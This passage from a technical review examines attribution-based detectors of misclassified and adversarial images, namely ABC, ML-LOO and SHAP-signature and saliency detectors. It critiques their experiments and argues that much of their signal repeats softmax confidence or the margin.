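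The reviewer concluded that the method doesn't need the theorem, since most people would accept that masking unimportant features rarely changes the output. The ratio is also a poor fit for the masking step, because it measures the effect per unit of change, whereas masking removes the feature's whole value. In a linear model, a pixel with value 0.01 and weight 10 is ten times as likely to be selected as one with value 1 and weight 1, although masking the first moves the logit by 0.1 and masking the second moves it by 1. As a result, nearly black pixels can take up many of the samples.

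ABC also can't test a prediction that depends on a dark object, because masking pixels that are already black does nothing. The reviewer suggested averaging over several reference inputs, as DeepSHAP does. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP values for neural networks.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) discuss ABC in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They mention a related weakness, which arises when the input has the same predicted class as the reference input. If the reference is a black picture that the classifier labels "night sky", masking pixels in a picture it wrongly labels "night sky" will probably not change the label. They also doubt that ABC would work on an unfamiliar input that lies well inside a stable region, and they would use a separate check for unfamiliar conditions. However, they consider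 ABC values comparable between models because the values correspond to probabilities. That seems too generous, because the share of masked copies that keep their label is a probability about those copies and has no fixed relation to the probability that the prediction is correct.

### The experiments

Jha and colleagues tested ABC on ImageNet and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, both accuracy and ABC fell. This shows that ABC tracks accuracy across groups of images, but not that it ranks correct predictions above wrong ones within a group.

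Jha and colleagues also gave the digit classifier pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and letters (notMNIST), on which every prediction is wrong. ABC was above 0.85 for 19% of the clothes, 26% of the letters and 70% of the ordinary digits. A detector that rejected inputs scoring 0.85 or lower would catch 81% of the clothes and 74% of the letters, but would also reject 30% of the digits. Typical networks misclassify only 1 or 2% of MNIST digits, so nearly all of those rejections would be false alarms. Used as a yes/no signal at this threshold, ABC has an AUROC of 0.76 for separating digits from clothes and 0.72 for digits from letters. Using the full range of scores may give a higher AUROC, but they don't report one.

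On the clothes and letters, DeepSHAP worked slightly better than Integrated Gradients as the source of attributions, and Integrated Gradients worked better than plain gradients.

The remaining experiments use adversarial inputs. Four attacks (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) spread small changes over ImageNet pictures, and the first two were also run on MNIST. In three other attacks, Jha and colleagues added a visible patch to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The banana and toaster patches had a size setting of 25%, and the baseball patch, made with a method called LaVAN, measured 50 by 50 pixels. ABC was low for most of the patched pictures. Jha and colleagues plot how many images fall below each ABC value but do not report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

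Some of these attacks might not need a new detector. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, so its images tend to have small margins, and a confidence score could well detect them. PGD often pushes an image far past the boundary, where a confidence score fails. The curves don't include the softmax probability on the same images, so they don't show which attacks it would already detect.

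Jha and colleagues compare ABC with a confidence score only on digits rotated by 50 degrees. The score comes from "calibrated scaling", in which a small model fitted on held-out data turns the logits into better calibrated probabilities. They didn't test ordinary errors separately. Their unmanipulated images form a single contrast group, which includes both images the classifier gets right and images it gets wrong.

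### The request for a comparison with Platt scaling

Even that comparison came about because the reviewers asked for it. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its reviews alongside it (NeurIPS reviews, 2019). One reviewer said that a caption in the submitted version described the softmax confidence as always high and not matching accuracy. The reviewer asked whether the confidence had been calibrated.

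The standard remedy is Platt scaling, which fits a simple function from logits to probabilities on held-out labelled data. Jha and colleagues argued that such data may be unavailable. The reviewer replied that people who train neural networks almost always keep a validation set. The reviewer also asked for the error AUROC or the gain in accuracy from rejecting the least confident predictions.

In response to the reviews, Jha and colleagues added a comparison with Platt scaling and a quantitative evaluation. One reviewer noted that Platt scaling also assigned lower confidence to the unfamiliar images and was missing from the quantitative evaluation. The reviewer was still unsure whether ABC was better and kept the rating at "marginally above acceptance threshold". The reviewer also suggested testing whether combining ABC with Platt scaling works better than Platt scaling alone. The published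 paper doesn't include this test, which is the added-value test described in the previous section.

A softmax probability can be too high for every input and still rank most mistakes at the bottom, so poor calibration is a weak argument for replacing it in an error detector. Kalita and Singh found that the maximum softmax probability had an error AUROC of 0.876, averaged over 16 combinations of dataset and convolutional network. The average was also 0.876 after temperature scaling, a one-parameter form of Platt scaling.

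### Label stability and distance to the boundary

Bloomfield and colleagues describe ABC as a way to detect inputs that lie in a noisy region or close to the boundary between two classes. The margin also approximates how close an input is to a boundary, and it requires no computation beyond the prediction.

The logit margin only approximates stability. To first order, the distance from an input to the boundary is the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. If two inputs both have a margin of 3 but their gradients have lengths 1 and 6, they are about 3 and 0.5 units from the boundary. A perturbation test is sensitive to this difference even though the margins are equal. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) reports only a mild relationship between the softmax probability and the chance that a label survives random noise, on two datasets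 of small photographs. However, the information in stability that confidence doesn't capture may be unrelated to whether the classifier is wrong.

Kalita and Singh's experiments suggest that on ordinary images it mostly doesn't. Their label stability is the same statistic as ABC, but uses their six mild changes instead of masking. In the 16 combinations above, its average error AUROC was 0.700, far below the softmax probability's. Among predictions with a softmax probability of at least 0.90, which include the silent failures, label stability was at chance (0.508), while the margin reached 0.773. Adding label stability to a model that already had the softmax probability and the margin raised the AUROC by 0.001.

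The weakness is partly due to coarse scores. Six alterations allow only seven possible values, and most confident predictions stay the same under all six, so they tie. ABC can use hundreds of copies and stronger alterations, which would break many of those ties. But when Kalita and Singh raised the strength of all six alterations in steps, the error AUROC of their combined stability score fell from 0.903 to 0.755, while that of the softmax probability stayed at 0.920. The only use of altered copies that beat the softmax probability on unmanipulated images was averaging the predictions over them (test-time augmentation).

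None of this tests ABC directly, because ABC chooses its alterations separately for each input, and masking may affect wrong predictions differently from correct ones. In the banana patch example, the wrong prediction depends on a small region, and masking that region changes the prediction back to "boat". Kalita and Singh saw something similar on photographs with added noise, where stability under blurring alone had an error AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise that caused the error. But the gain from their stability features was only 0.009 when the model that combined them with confidence was trained only on clean images.

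Masking can seldom remove the cause of an ordinary error so cleanly. If a classifier labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow, masking the snow might correct the label. But masking the few red pixels of a correctly labelled ladybird on a leaf would also change its label, which would lower the prediction's ABC score.

Masking can also introduce artefacts that change the predicted label. The review *Generating and leveraging explanations of AI/ML models in materials and manufacturing research* describes tests in which researchers greyed out pixels in scans of carbon-fibre composite, in order of importance. Changing fewer than 5% of the pixels often moved an image into the "foreign objects" category, whichever attribution method had chosen them. The review links this to the greater number of artefacts in that category's images. The researchers nevertheless proposed using such measures to identify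 misclassifications. If grey or black holes resemble one of the classes, an unstable label may indicate little more than how close the input was to that class.

One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that an attacker who knows about ABC could manipulate the attribution map to give an adversarial input a high ABC value. Jha and colleagues reply in the paper that fooling the classifier and its confidence measure together is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but they ran no adaptive attack. Kalita and Singh ran one against their own stability score. Adding a moderate penalty for instability to the attack reduced its success rate from 98% to 70% and the AUROC for detecting attacked images from 0.81 to 0.67. A heavy penalty reduced the AUROC to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks succeeded. These results support the claim that having to evade a stability check makes it harder to fool the classifier,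 at least for one type of attack and a stability score other than ABC.

### Changes in the attribution itself

ABC uses the attribution only to choose what to mask. A detector could instead recompute the attribution on slightly noisy copies of the input and measure how much it changes. This could help detect wrong predictions even when the predicted class stays the same, if their attributions are less stable than those of correct predictions.

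Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, define such a score for tables of business data. They add random noise to each numerical feature in proportion to its size, recompute the SHAP values, and take the average absolute change. The most important feature gets the largest weight, the second half of that, the third a third, and so on. With φ for the SHAP values, the score is

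CIES = max(0, 1 − weighted change in φ / weighted size of φ)

so that 1 means perfectly stable. In the lender's linear classifier, noise of 5% changes each SHAP value by about 4% of its size on average. Both applicants then get an expected score of 0.96, although their ABC values were 1 and 0.5. In a linear model this score can't help to find errors at all, because it is the same for every applicant. It varies only when the classifier is curved or has jumps, as the decision trees in their experiments do. Văduva and colleagues compared model families, class balancing and noise levels on customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover. None of their six research questions is whether wrong predictions have lower scores.

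Any such score partly repeats information already available from the model's output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that SHAP values can be stable only if the model's output is. Because of completeness, if noise changes the logit by 0.5, the SHAP values must change by at least 0.5 in total. A detector could measure the change in the logit by running the classifier on the noisy copies, without computing any attributions.

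Attributions can also change when the output doesn't, because they can shift between features while their sum stays the same. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, describes manipulated inputs that change the attribution map but not the prediction. To isolate this kind of change, *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) compares attributions only among similar inputs with the same predicted class and nearly equal logits. The same restriction would suit an error detector, because any remaining instability could not come from a change in the output.

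Evidence on how far instability overlaps with uncertainty is mixed. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adding more noise to photographs of plants made the network less certain and its saliency maps less similar to the originals, and the two trends had a perfect rank correlation. But this correlation is across noise levels, so almost anything that noise damages would show it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares individual predictions, using repeated SHAP runs on the same input instead of noisy copies. Explanations generally varied more for predictions with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those above 0.9 or below 0.1. But some confident predictions had feature rankings that varied as much as random rankings, because tiny fluctuations can reorder attributions when they are all small. A detector based on rankings could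 therefore raise false alarms on confident, correct predictions.

Stability also depends on the attribution method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) measured map stability for three chest X-ray networks, all with an AUC above 99%, using two relatives of Grad-CAM. InceptionV3 had the most stable maps with LayerCAM, but with Grad-CAM++ its stability score was 17.3% lower and DenseNet201 ranked first. They compared whole networks, but what counts as unstable would also depend on the attribution method for a detector that flags single predictions.

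No published study seems to use attribution instability to predict errors and compare it with the softmax probability on the same predictions. A test of whether instability adds value should compare detectors with and without it, and should also give both the change in the model's output across the noisy copies. The signal would also have to justify the extra computation, since running Integrated Gradients at 50 points on the original input and ten noisy copies requires 550 gradient computations per prediction.

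*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* comes closest. It measures the rank correlation between saliency maps before and after six mild changes to each picture, for both Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients. It also has a rule for rejecting uncertain predictions, but that rule does not use the stability score. The study uses the score only to audit the finished system and explicitly does not treat stable maps as evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

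## Spread of attribution scores: ML-LOO

ABC masks pixels and counts how often the predicted class stays the same, but ignores how much each masked pixel changes the class probability. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020) use these changes in *ML-LOO*. They observed that the changes vary more from pixel to pixel in adversarial images than in unmanipulated ones, so they flag an image when the variation is large. They conjecture that attacks push images into unstable regions of the classifier's decision surface.

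### The spread score

Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts for image x. ML-LOO uses leave-one-out masking, so the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to 0)

where both terms refer to the class predicted for the original image. A feature is one colour value of one pixel. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, so the classifier has to run 3,073 times for a single prediction. Yang and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest masking only a random sample of pixels.

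The score is the interquartile range of the attributions, which is the 75th percentile minus the 25th. Suppose two images have only eight features each:

| Image | Attributions | Interquartile range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.02, 0, −0.05, −0.05, −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

In the first image, one feature accounts for nearly all of the effect. The interquartile range excludes it and depends on the features in the middle of the list, which hardly matter. In the second image, many features matter a little, in both directions. The interquartile range correctly ranks the second image as more suspicious, but the standard deviation ranks the first higher.

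The choice of spread measure mattered less on real images. In an appendix to the first version of the paper, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared the interquartile range, standard deviation and median absolute deviation on CIFAR-10 under three attacks. All three measures worked well, and the interquartile range had the highest AUROC for each attack.

This single-layer score needs no training beyond a threshold. The multi-layer version, which gives ML-LOO its name, applies the same calculation to hidden neurons. If hₙ(x) is the output of neuron n, the attribution of feature i to that neuron is

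hₙ(x) − hₙ(x with feature i set to 0)

The masked copies already pass through the whole network, so recording the hidden neurons' outputs takes no extra runs. ML-LOO computes a spread for each neuron and combines the spreads into one score with a logistic regression. Fitting the regression requires both adversarial and unmanipulated images.

### The main experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the multi-layer version on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, and a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet for the CIFAR datasets. For each attack, they made 2,000 adversarial images from test images that the network had classified correctly. They trained the detectors on half of these, along with their originals, and tested them on the other half.

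In this design, every original is classified correctly and every altered copy is misclassified. The AUROC therefore measures how well ML-LOO detects errors, but only errors caused by the alterations. The experiments can't show whether ML-LOO would detect an error on an unaltered input, such as a misclassified photo of a husky.

Yang and colleagues chose six attacks. FGSM and PGD limit how much any one pixel changes. The Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and Boundary attacks keep the total change small, and JSMA changes as few pixels as it can. The three rival detectors all work with the network's hidden layers:

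- KD+BU combines an estimate of how densely training examples surround the input with a measure of the network's uncertainty.
- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) uses the distances from the input to its nearest neighbours.
- The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and measures how far the input lies from it.

ML-LOO was not compared with the maximum softmax probability or the margin. The table gives the AUROC for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of adversarial images that ML-LOO detects at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of the original images.

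| Attack | KD+BU | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO | ML-LOO, detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.673 | 0.972 | 0.770 | 0.997 | 82% |
| PGD | 0.834 | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.999 | 96% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.623 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.995 | 86% |
| DeepFool | 0.618 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 89% |
| Boundary | 0.676 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 92% |
| JSMA | 0.614 | 0.986 | 0.941 | 0.981 | 46% |

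On MNIST, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 1.000 for every attack. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet it stayed between 0.964 and 1.000, while LID fell to between 0.71 and 0.74 for four of the attacks. For those four, though, ML-LOO detected only 33% to 49% of the adversarial images at 1% false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with the DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector found more than ML-LOO at that false alarm rate for four attacks, for example 62% against 31% for the Boundary attack. (The CIFAR-100 results for the DenseNet are identical for two different sets of attacks, probably because of a printing error, so they are best ignored.)

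KD+BU is a weak baseline for comparison. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), which introduced LID, had already reported large improvements over it. *MEAD* (2022), which evaluated adversarial detectors against several attacks at once, found KD+BU worse than random guessing in most settings. LID is a stronger baseline, but according to *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review with its own experiments, it raises many false alarms on every dataset except MNIST after training on some attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

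A user rarely knows which attack to train for. Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on Carlini-Wagner images and tested it on the other attacks. Its AUROC stayed above 0.98 for DeepFool, Boundary and JSMA but dropped to 0.879 for PGD and 0.796 for FGSM. At a 1% false alarm rate, it detected only 4% of the FGSM images.

### Why the output spread may repeat confidence

The following argument comes from the formula for φᵢ, and Yang and colleagues don't make it. Take a yes/no classifier that gives its predicted class the probability p. If masking a feature lowers the logit for that class by a small amount dz, the probability falls by about

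p(1 − p) × dz

The same factor links the size of a gradient to confidence. For dz = 0.1, the attribution is 0.024 if p = 0.6 but only 0.001 if p = 0.99. Two images whose features have identical effects on the logit can therefore have spreads that differ by a factor of 24, just because the classifier is more confident about one of them.

The factor multiplies every attribution, so it also multiplies the interquartile range:

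spread of φ ≈ p(1 − p) × spread of the logit changes

The approximation holds only for small changes, but the interquartile range depends on the middle half of the features, where the changes are usually small. With more than two classes, the factor is the same, and dz becomes the change in the predicted class's logit minus a weighted average of the changes in the other logits.

How closely the score follows confidence depends on which of the two terms varies more between images. The first term shrinks 240-fold as p rises from 0.6 to 0.999, and neural networks often give probabilities of 0.999 or higher. Unless the spread of the logit changes varies on a similar scale, the score will mostly rank images by confidence, which can be computed with one run of the classifier, while the score needs thousands.

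The argument also implies that the single-layer score should fail when an attack gives the wrong class a probability near 1, because p(1 − p) is then tiny, so the spread is small and the image looks safe. Yang and colleagues report this failure. They write that the interquartile range "suffers from the same problem" as LID, which other researchers had found to perform badly when an attack produces wrong predictions at many levels of confidence. They conclude that such detectors may only recognise adversarial images close to the decision boundary, which a confidence score also recognises.

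Three of the attacks in the main experiments (DeepFool, Boundary and standard Carlini-Wagner) tend to produce such images, so a margin might separate many of them from their originals without masking.

Yang and colleagues do not report either of two simple checks on how much of the spread reflects confidence. The first is to compute the attributions on the logit margin, which removes the factor p(1 − p). (Attribution entropy also removes it.) The second is the added-value test, which here compares a model that uses only the margin with one that uses both the margin and the interquartile range.

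### What the hidden neurons add

A hidden neuron's output doesn't pass through the softmax function, so a confident prediction doesn't shrink its attributions in this way. Yang and colleagues also expect the middle layers to retain signs of uncertainty. A slightly altered image starts close to its original, and its internal representation gradually moves away from the original's across the layers until the last layer assigns the wrong class with high confidence.

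They tested this by controlling how confident the wrong predictions were. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a parameter c, the amount by which the logit of a wrong class must exceed that of the true class. At c = 0 the image lies just past the decision boundary, while a large c produces a confident mistake. For a mixed set, they drew c at random from the odd numbers from 1 to 29, so that the adversarial images had roughly the same distribution of confidence as the originals.

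Of the paper's experiments, this one comes closest to controlling for confidence. If the two distributions match, confidence alone has an AUROC of about 0.5, although Yang and colleagues don't report the figure. On the mixed set, multi-layer ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.620 for KD+BU, 0.649 for LID and 0.640 for the Mahalanobis detector. The hidden neurons therefore seem to contain information about these attacks that confidence lacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, ML-LOO detected only 25% of the mixed images, whereas it detected 86% in the main experiment.

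The same detector also had an AUROC of only 0.711 on the low-confidence images alone, compared with 0.995 in the main experiment, where ML-LOO was trained only on low-confidence attacks. The images are probably the same, because KD+BU has identical results on both sets. The drop is most likely because the logistic regression in the main experiment could learn that a large output spread, and hence low confidence, indicates an attack. Training on mixed confidence removes that clue. If this is right, a good part of the 0.995 came from information that a margin already provides.

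Even the result on the mixed set doesn't show that attributions are needed, because a detector could use the hidden activations directly, which takes only one run of the classifier. The right comparison is the same-labels baseline, here a logistic regression on the confidence score and the activations of the same neurons, fitted to the same 2,000 training images. LID and the Mahalanobis detector also learn from these images and use hidden activations, but they reduce the activations to distances, whereas ML-LOO keeps a separate number for every neuron. ML-LOO's advantage over them might come from that extra detail.

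*Segmentation Fault* (Al Bared and Nassar, 2021) reimplemented ML-LOO and tested the contribution of the hidden neurons separately. It used a 26-layer network with 89% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and compared three sets of spreads as detector inputs: those for the predicted class alone, for all ten output classes, and for about 3,800 neurons, including the ten outputs. The table shows the AUROC with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, as the detector.

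| Attack | Predicted class | Ten outputs | Outputs and hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.737 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| PGD | 0.740 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| DeepFool | 0.750 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.956 |

Most of the improvement comes from using all ten outputs, and the hidden neurons add at most 0.03. In the paper's second set of results, their effect ranges from a loss of 0.066 for DeepFool to a gain of 0.042 for FGSM, so it is hardly larger than the variation between runs. With a random forest as the detector, adding the hidden neurons lowered the AUROC for the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.929 to 0.660, presumably because 3,800 inputs were too many for about 6,000 training images.

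Except for Carlini-Wagner, these values are all far below those Yang and colleagues report. The network and attack settings differ, and some of the altered images may not have been misclassified. In one batch, the classifier still labelled 41% of the images correctly after the weakest FGSM attack. Al Bared and Nassar don't include a confidence baseline either, so their study shows how little the hidden neurons add to the output spreads but not what the output spreads add to the margin.

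They mainly wanted to make ML-LOO faster. Masking every pixel took about a minute for 128 images on a graphics processor, so they blacked out whole segments of the picture instead, which reduces the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 100 on such small images. With roughly 100 segments per image, the AUROC stayed within 0.04 of pixel-by-pixel masking for three attacks and was higher for DeepFool, so the detector apparently doesn't need the effect of every pixel.

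### Later tests of the single-layer score

In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) compared their own detector with the interquartile range, but computed the attributions with Integrated Gradients. The interquartile range's AUROC, averaged over 14 combinations of attack and strength, was 0.90 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.61 with a ResNet and 0.51, about chance, with VGG, an older convolutional network.

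This isn't a test of the original score, because the two attribution methods depend on confidence to different degrees. For a network with a single layer, Bhusal and colleagues derive a closed form for Integrated Gradients:

aᵢ = [F(x) − F(r)] × (feature i's share of the change in the logit between r and x)

Suppose F is the predicted probability p, and p = 0.5 at the reference input r. Integrated Gradients then gives a feature that contributes 0.1 to the logit a score of 0.025 if the prediction has p = 0.6 and 0.011 if it has p = 0.99. Leave-one-out masking gives 0.024 and 0.001. In this simple case, Integrated Gradients scores therefore depend much less on confidence than leave-one-out scores do, and they do not depend on it at all if F is the logit.

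If the spread detects attacks mainly through confidence, Integrated Gradients should work less well than masking. Yang and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, and the results in *PASA* are consistent with it. But other explanations are possible. Many of the attacks in *PASA* were strong, changing pixels by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255, and such attacks often produce very confident mistakes.

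Bhusal and colleagues propose a detector that adds noise to the input and measures how much the logits and attributions change. Its average AUROC was 0.83 on MNIST and 0.80 and 0.93 for the two CIFAR-10 networks. They argue from the closed form that the change in the attributions roughly follows the change in the output. This makes the attributions look partly redundant in their detector as well.

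*SoK* (2022), a study of explanation methods for computer security, also found that spread can detect adversarial inputs, but only with a measure and threshold chosen for each dataset. The approach was unsuitable for large ImageNet images and couldn't detect Carlini-Wagner attacks with mixed confidence. Of two security experts who looked at the attribution maps, one saw little difference between normal and adversarial images, while the other saw concentrated pixels in the normal maps and scattered ones in the adversarial maps. Yang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which fooled both the classifier and a single-layer detector on 93% of images, compared with 36% for the multi-layer version.

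*Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) compares ML-LOO with confidence, which the other studies do not. It tests classifiers made of many decision trees on eight yes/no tasks, six with tabular data and two with small images. The confidence score is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the predicted probability of one class, so it is 1 at the decision boundary and 0 for a certain prediction. The paper's version of ML-LOO is the standard deviation of the leave-one-out attributions for the output, so it corresponds to the single-layer score.

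For each task, they generated the closest adversarial examples, then two more sets with changes limited to two and five times the median size of those minimal changes. Confidence detected the closest examples well on every task and with every classifier type. Detection usually got worse as the changes grew, because the classifiers assigned higher confidence to their mistakes. On a speech-sound task with five features, the average score was 0.017 for normal inputs, 0.68 for the closest adversarial ones and 0.008 for those with the largest changes, which made the last group look safer than the normal inputs.

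ML-LOO showed the same pattern with XGBoost classifiers. It was generally effective for the closest examples and deteriorated for the more distant ones, as expected if its spread contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor comes from the logistic function, which XGBoost uses to convert the sum of its trees' outputs to a probability.

Random forests usually average the probabilities from their trees, so the argument doesn't apply to them. With random forests and a variant trained to resist attacks, ML-LOO did extremely poorly on several datasets. One was ijcnn1, a tabular dataset with 22 features, on which the classifier's own confidence score was the better detector and detected most adversarial examples even when the changes were large. ML-LOO worked best on the two image tasks. Devos and colleagues don't combine it with the confidence score, so it could still improve detection slightly when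 the two are used together.

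## Detectors trained on SHAP values and saliency maps of adversarial images

ML-LOO keeps only the spread of the attributions and discards which features received them. A detector can instead take the whole attribution vector as input and learn from examples which patterns are associated with attacks. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) trained such a detector on SHAP values in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They computed the values for the neurons of the classifier's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, rather than for the pixels.

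Fidel and colleagues start from a distinction that Ilyas and colleagues draw between robust and non-robust features. Both kinds predict the class. Robust features, such as the wheels of a car, survive small changes to the image, while non-robust features look like random patterns to people, and a small change can reverse them. Since an attack mostly alters non-robust features, Fidel and colleagues expected predictions on adversarial images to rely more on those features, and expected this to show in the SHAP values.

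### The SHAP signature

The method has three steps:

1. Collect normal images and adversarial ones. To make each adversarial image, a program randomly picks a normal image, an attack, a distance measure, the attack's settings and a target class. It keeps the result only if the classifier predicts the target class.
2. Compute the SHAP value of every penultimate-layer neuron for every class, and join the values into one vector, the "XAI signature".
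3. Train a neural network with three hidden layers to tell normal signatures from adversarial ones.

The CIFAR-10 classifier, a 56-layer ResNet, has 64 neurons in its penultimate layer and ten classes, so each signature has 640 numbers. The MNIST classifier has 128 neurons in that layer, so its signatures have 1,280 numbers. The CIFAR-10 detector was trained on 19,463 normal and 10,134 adversarial images.

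| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Normal test images | 9,339 | 9,910 |
| Adversarial test images | 7,995 | 9,679 |
| AUROC, attacks seen in training | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| AUROC, tested attack left out of training | 0.965 | 0.973 |

For the last row, they removed one combination of attack algorithm and distance measure at a time, trained a new detector on the rest and tested it on the missing combination. Leaving a combination out hardly changed the result. But the detector may still have trained on very similar attacks, because PGD under one distance measure can stay in the training set when PGD under another is left out. The test is therefore easier than detecting a wholly new kind of attack.

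### The last-layer identity

In both classifiers, only one layer of weights separates the explained neurons from the class scores. This makes the SHAP values easy to work out by hand, at least if they explain logits. The logit of class c is

z_c = b_c + Σⱼ w_cj hⱼ

where hⱼ is the activation of neuron j, w_cj is its weight for class c and b_c is a constant. Because the logit is a plain sum, switching neuron j from its background value to its actual value changes it by the same amount whatever the order of the switches. The SHAP value is therefore

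φ_cj = w_cj × (hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)

where h̄ⱼ is the neuron's average activation over the background set.

The weights and averages are the same for every image, and only the activation hⱼ varies. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 0.5, a weight of 2 for "cat" and a weight of −1 for "truck". If its activation is 1.5, its SHAP values for the two classes are 2 and −1. If its activation is 2.5, they are 4 and −2. Either SHAP value is enough to calculate the other and the activation. The 640 numbers in a CIFAR-10 signature are therefore 64 activations, each shifted by a constant and multiplied by ten different weights, one per class.

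The copying doesn't let the detector compute anything new. A unit in its first hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the signature, with a weight v_cj for each entry, and

Σ_c Σⱼ v_cj φ_cj = Σⱼ uⱼ (hⱼ − h̄ⱼ), where uⱼ = Σ_c v_cj w_cj

A unit that receives the 64 raw activations can compute the same sum with the weights uⱼ and a suitable constant. Conversely, if every neuron has a nonzero weight for at least one class, a detector that takes signatures as input can reproduce any detector that takes activations. The two can then represent the same functions, so any difference in performance would have to come from training. Training could produce a difference because the multipliers enlarge the inputs from neurons with strong connections to the class scores. The multipliers would matter more in a detector that measures distances between signatures, since it has no first layer that could learn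 to undo the scaling.

The identity also suggests a simpler reading of an illustration in the paper. Fidel and colleagues draw each signature as a grid with one row per neuron and one column per class. Pictures of cars share five distinctive rows, with strong positive values for "automobile" and "truck". When an attack makes the classifier label a car "cat", two of those rows remain and part of a pattern typical of cats appears. They speculate that the two surviving rows are robust features. On the logit scale, the weights fix the pattern within each row and the image determines only its strength and sign, so a single column of 64 activations would show the same mixture of car and cat patterns.

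### Logits or softmax probabilities

Fidel and colleagues don't state which output they explained. Their notation calls the last layer's output the "final softmax output", which suggests they explained probabilities. If so, the identity no longer holds exactly.

A yes/no classifier shows what changes. They computed the SHAP values with DeepExplainer, which approximates them with the rules of DeepLIFT. With a single reference input r, those rules give neuron j the value

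φⱼ = wⱼ (hⱼ − rⱼ) × (p − p_r) / (z − z_r)

where rⱼ, z_r and p_r are the neuron's activation, the logit and the probability at the reference. This matches the closed form for Integrated Gradients in *PASA*, with neurons in place of pixels. The first part is the SHAP value on the logit scale, and the fraction is the same for every neuron but depends on how confident the classifier is. The signature is still a rescaled copy of the activations, but the scale now varies from image to image.

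With ten classes, each probability depends on all ten logits, so one neuron's ten SHAP values no longer keep fixed proportions. This makes the signature a more complicated function of the 64 activations but can't make it more informative, because the image still affects it only through those activations.

Confidence is also easier to calculate from SHAP values on the probability scale than on the logit scale, because the 64 SHAP values for the predicted class sum to the maximum softmax probability minus a constant for that class.

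### The comparisons that are missing

A SHAP-based detector's AUROC of 0.966 could come from the classifier's confidence, from other information in the activations, or from some advantage of the SHAP format. Separating these explanations requires two baselines on the same test images, the maximum softmax probability and the same three-layer detector trained on the raw activations with the same labels. The second baseline would need only one run of the classifier per image and no SHAP computation.

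Fidel and colleagues ran neither. They list published results for seven earlier detectors, including one by Metzen and colleagues that takes the activations of internal layers as input. That detector's accuracy averaged 0.87 when the training and test attacks were the same. The figure doesn't show whether SHAP values improve on activations, because it is an accuracy rather than an AUROC and comes from different classifiers and a different set of attacks.

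The detector also wasn't meant to find ordinary errors, unlike the SHAP detectors for bank alerts and spam filters covered later. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93.39% of the 10,000 test images, and the detector's test set has exactly 9,339 normal images, so Fidel and colleagues probably removed the misclassified ones. If they had kept them, those images would have been labeled "normal", and the detector would have been scored as correct for accepting a misclassified photograph of a dog.

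### Saliency maps stacked on the image

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a detector on pixel-level attributions in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*. For each image, they computed the input gradient of the classifier's output and stacked this map on the image as extra channels, so a three-channel colour image became a six-channel input. They then trained a convolutional network on these inputs to separate clean images from attacked ones.

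The idea behind these detectors was that an image and its saliency map should match. An attacked picture of a yawl still looks like a yawl, but its saliency map belongs to the wrong class. Detectors may also learn a cruder clue. Attacks such as FGSM use the classifier's gradient to compute the perturbation they add to an image, and Zhang and colleagues observe that on MNIST the saliency map of an attacked digit looks similar to that perturbation. They did not see this similarity on larger photographs. Ordinary misclassified images contain no added perturbation, so this clue would not help a detector find them.

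On MNIST, the detector classified at least 99% of both clean and attacked images correctly for each of four attacks. The figures were between 91% and 98% on CIFAR-10, and between 84% and 94% on ten classes from ImageNet. Accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the attacks used in training. With FGSM on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the largest of four perturbation sizes was 58% accurate on the smallest, while one trained on the smallest was 91% accurate on the largest.

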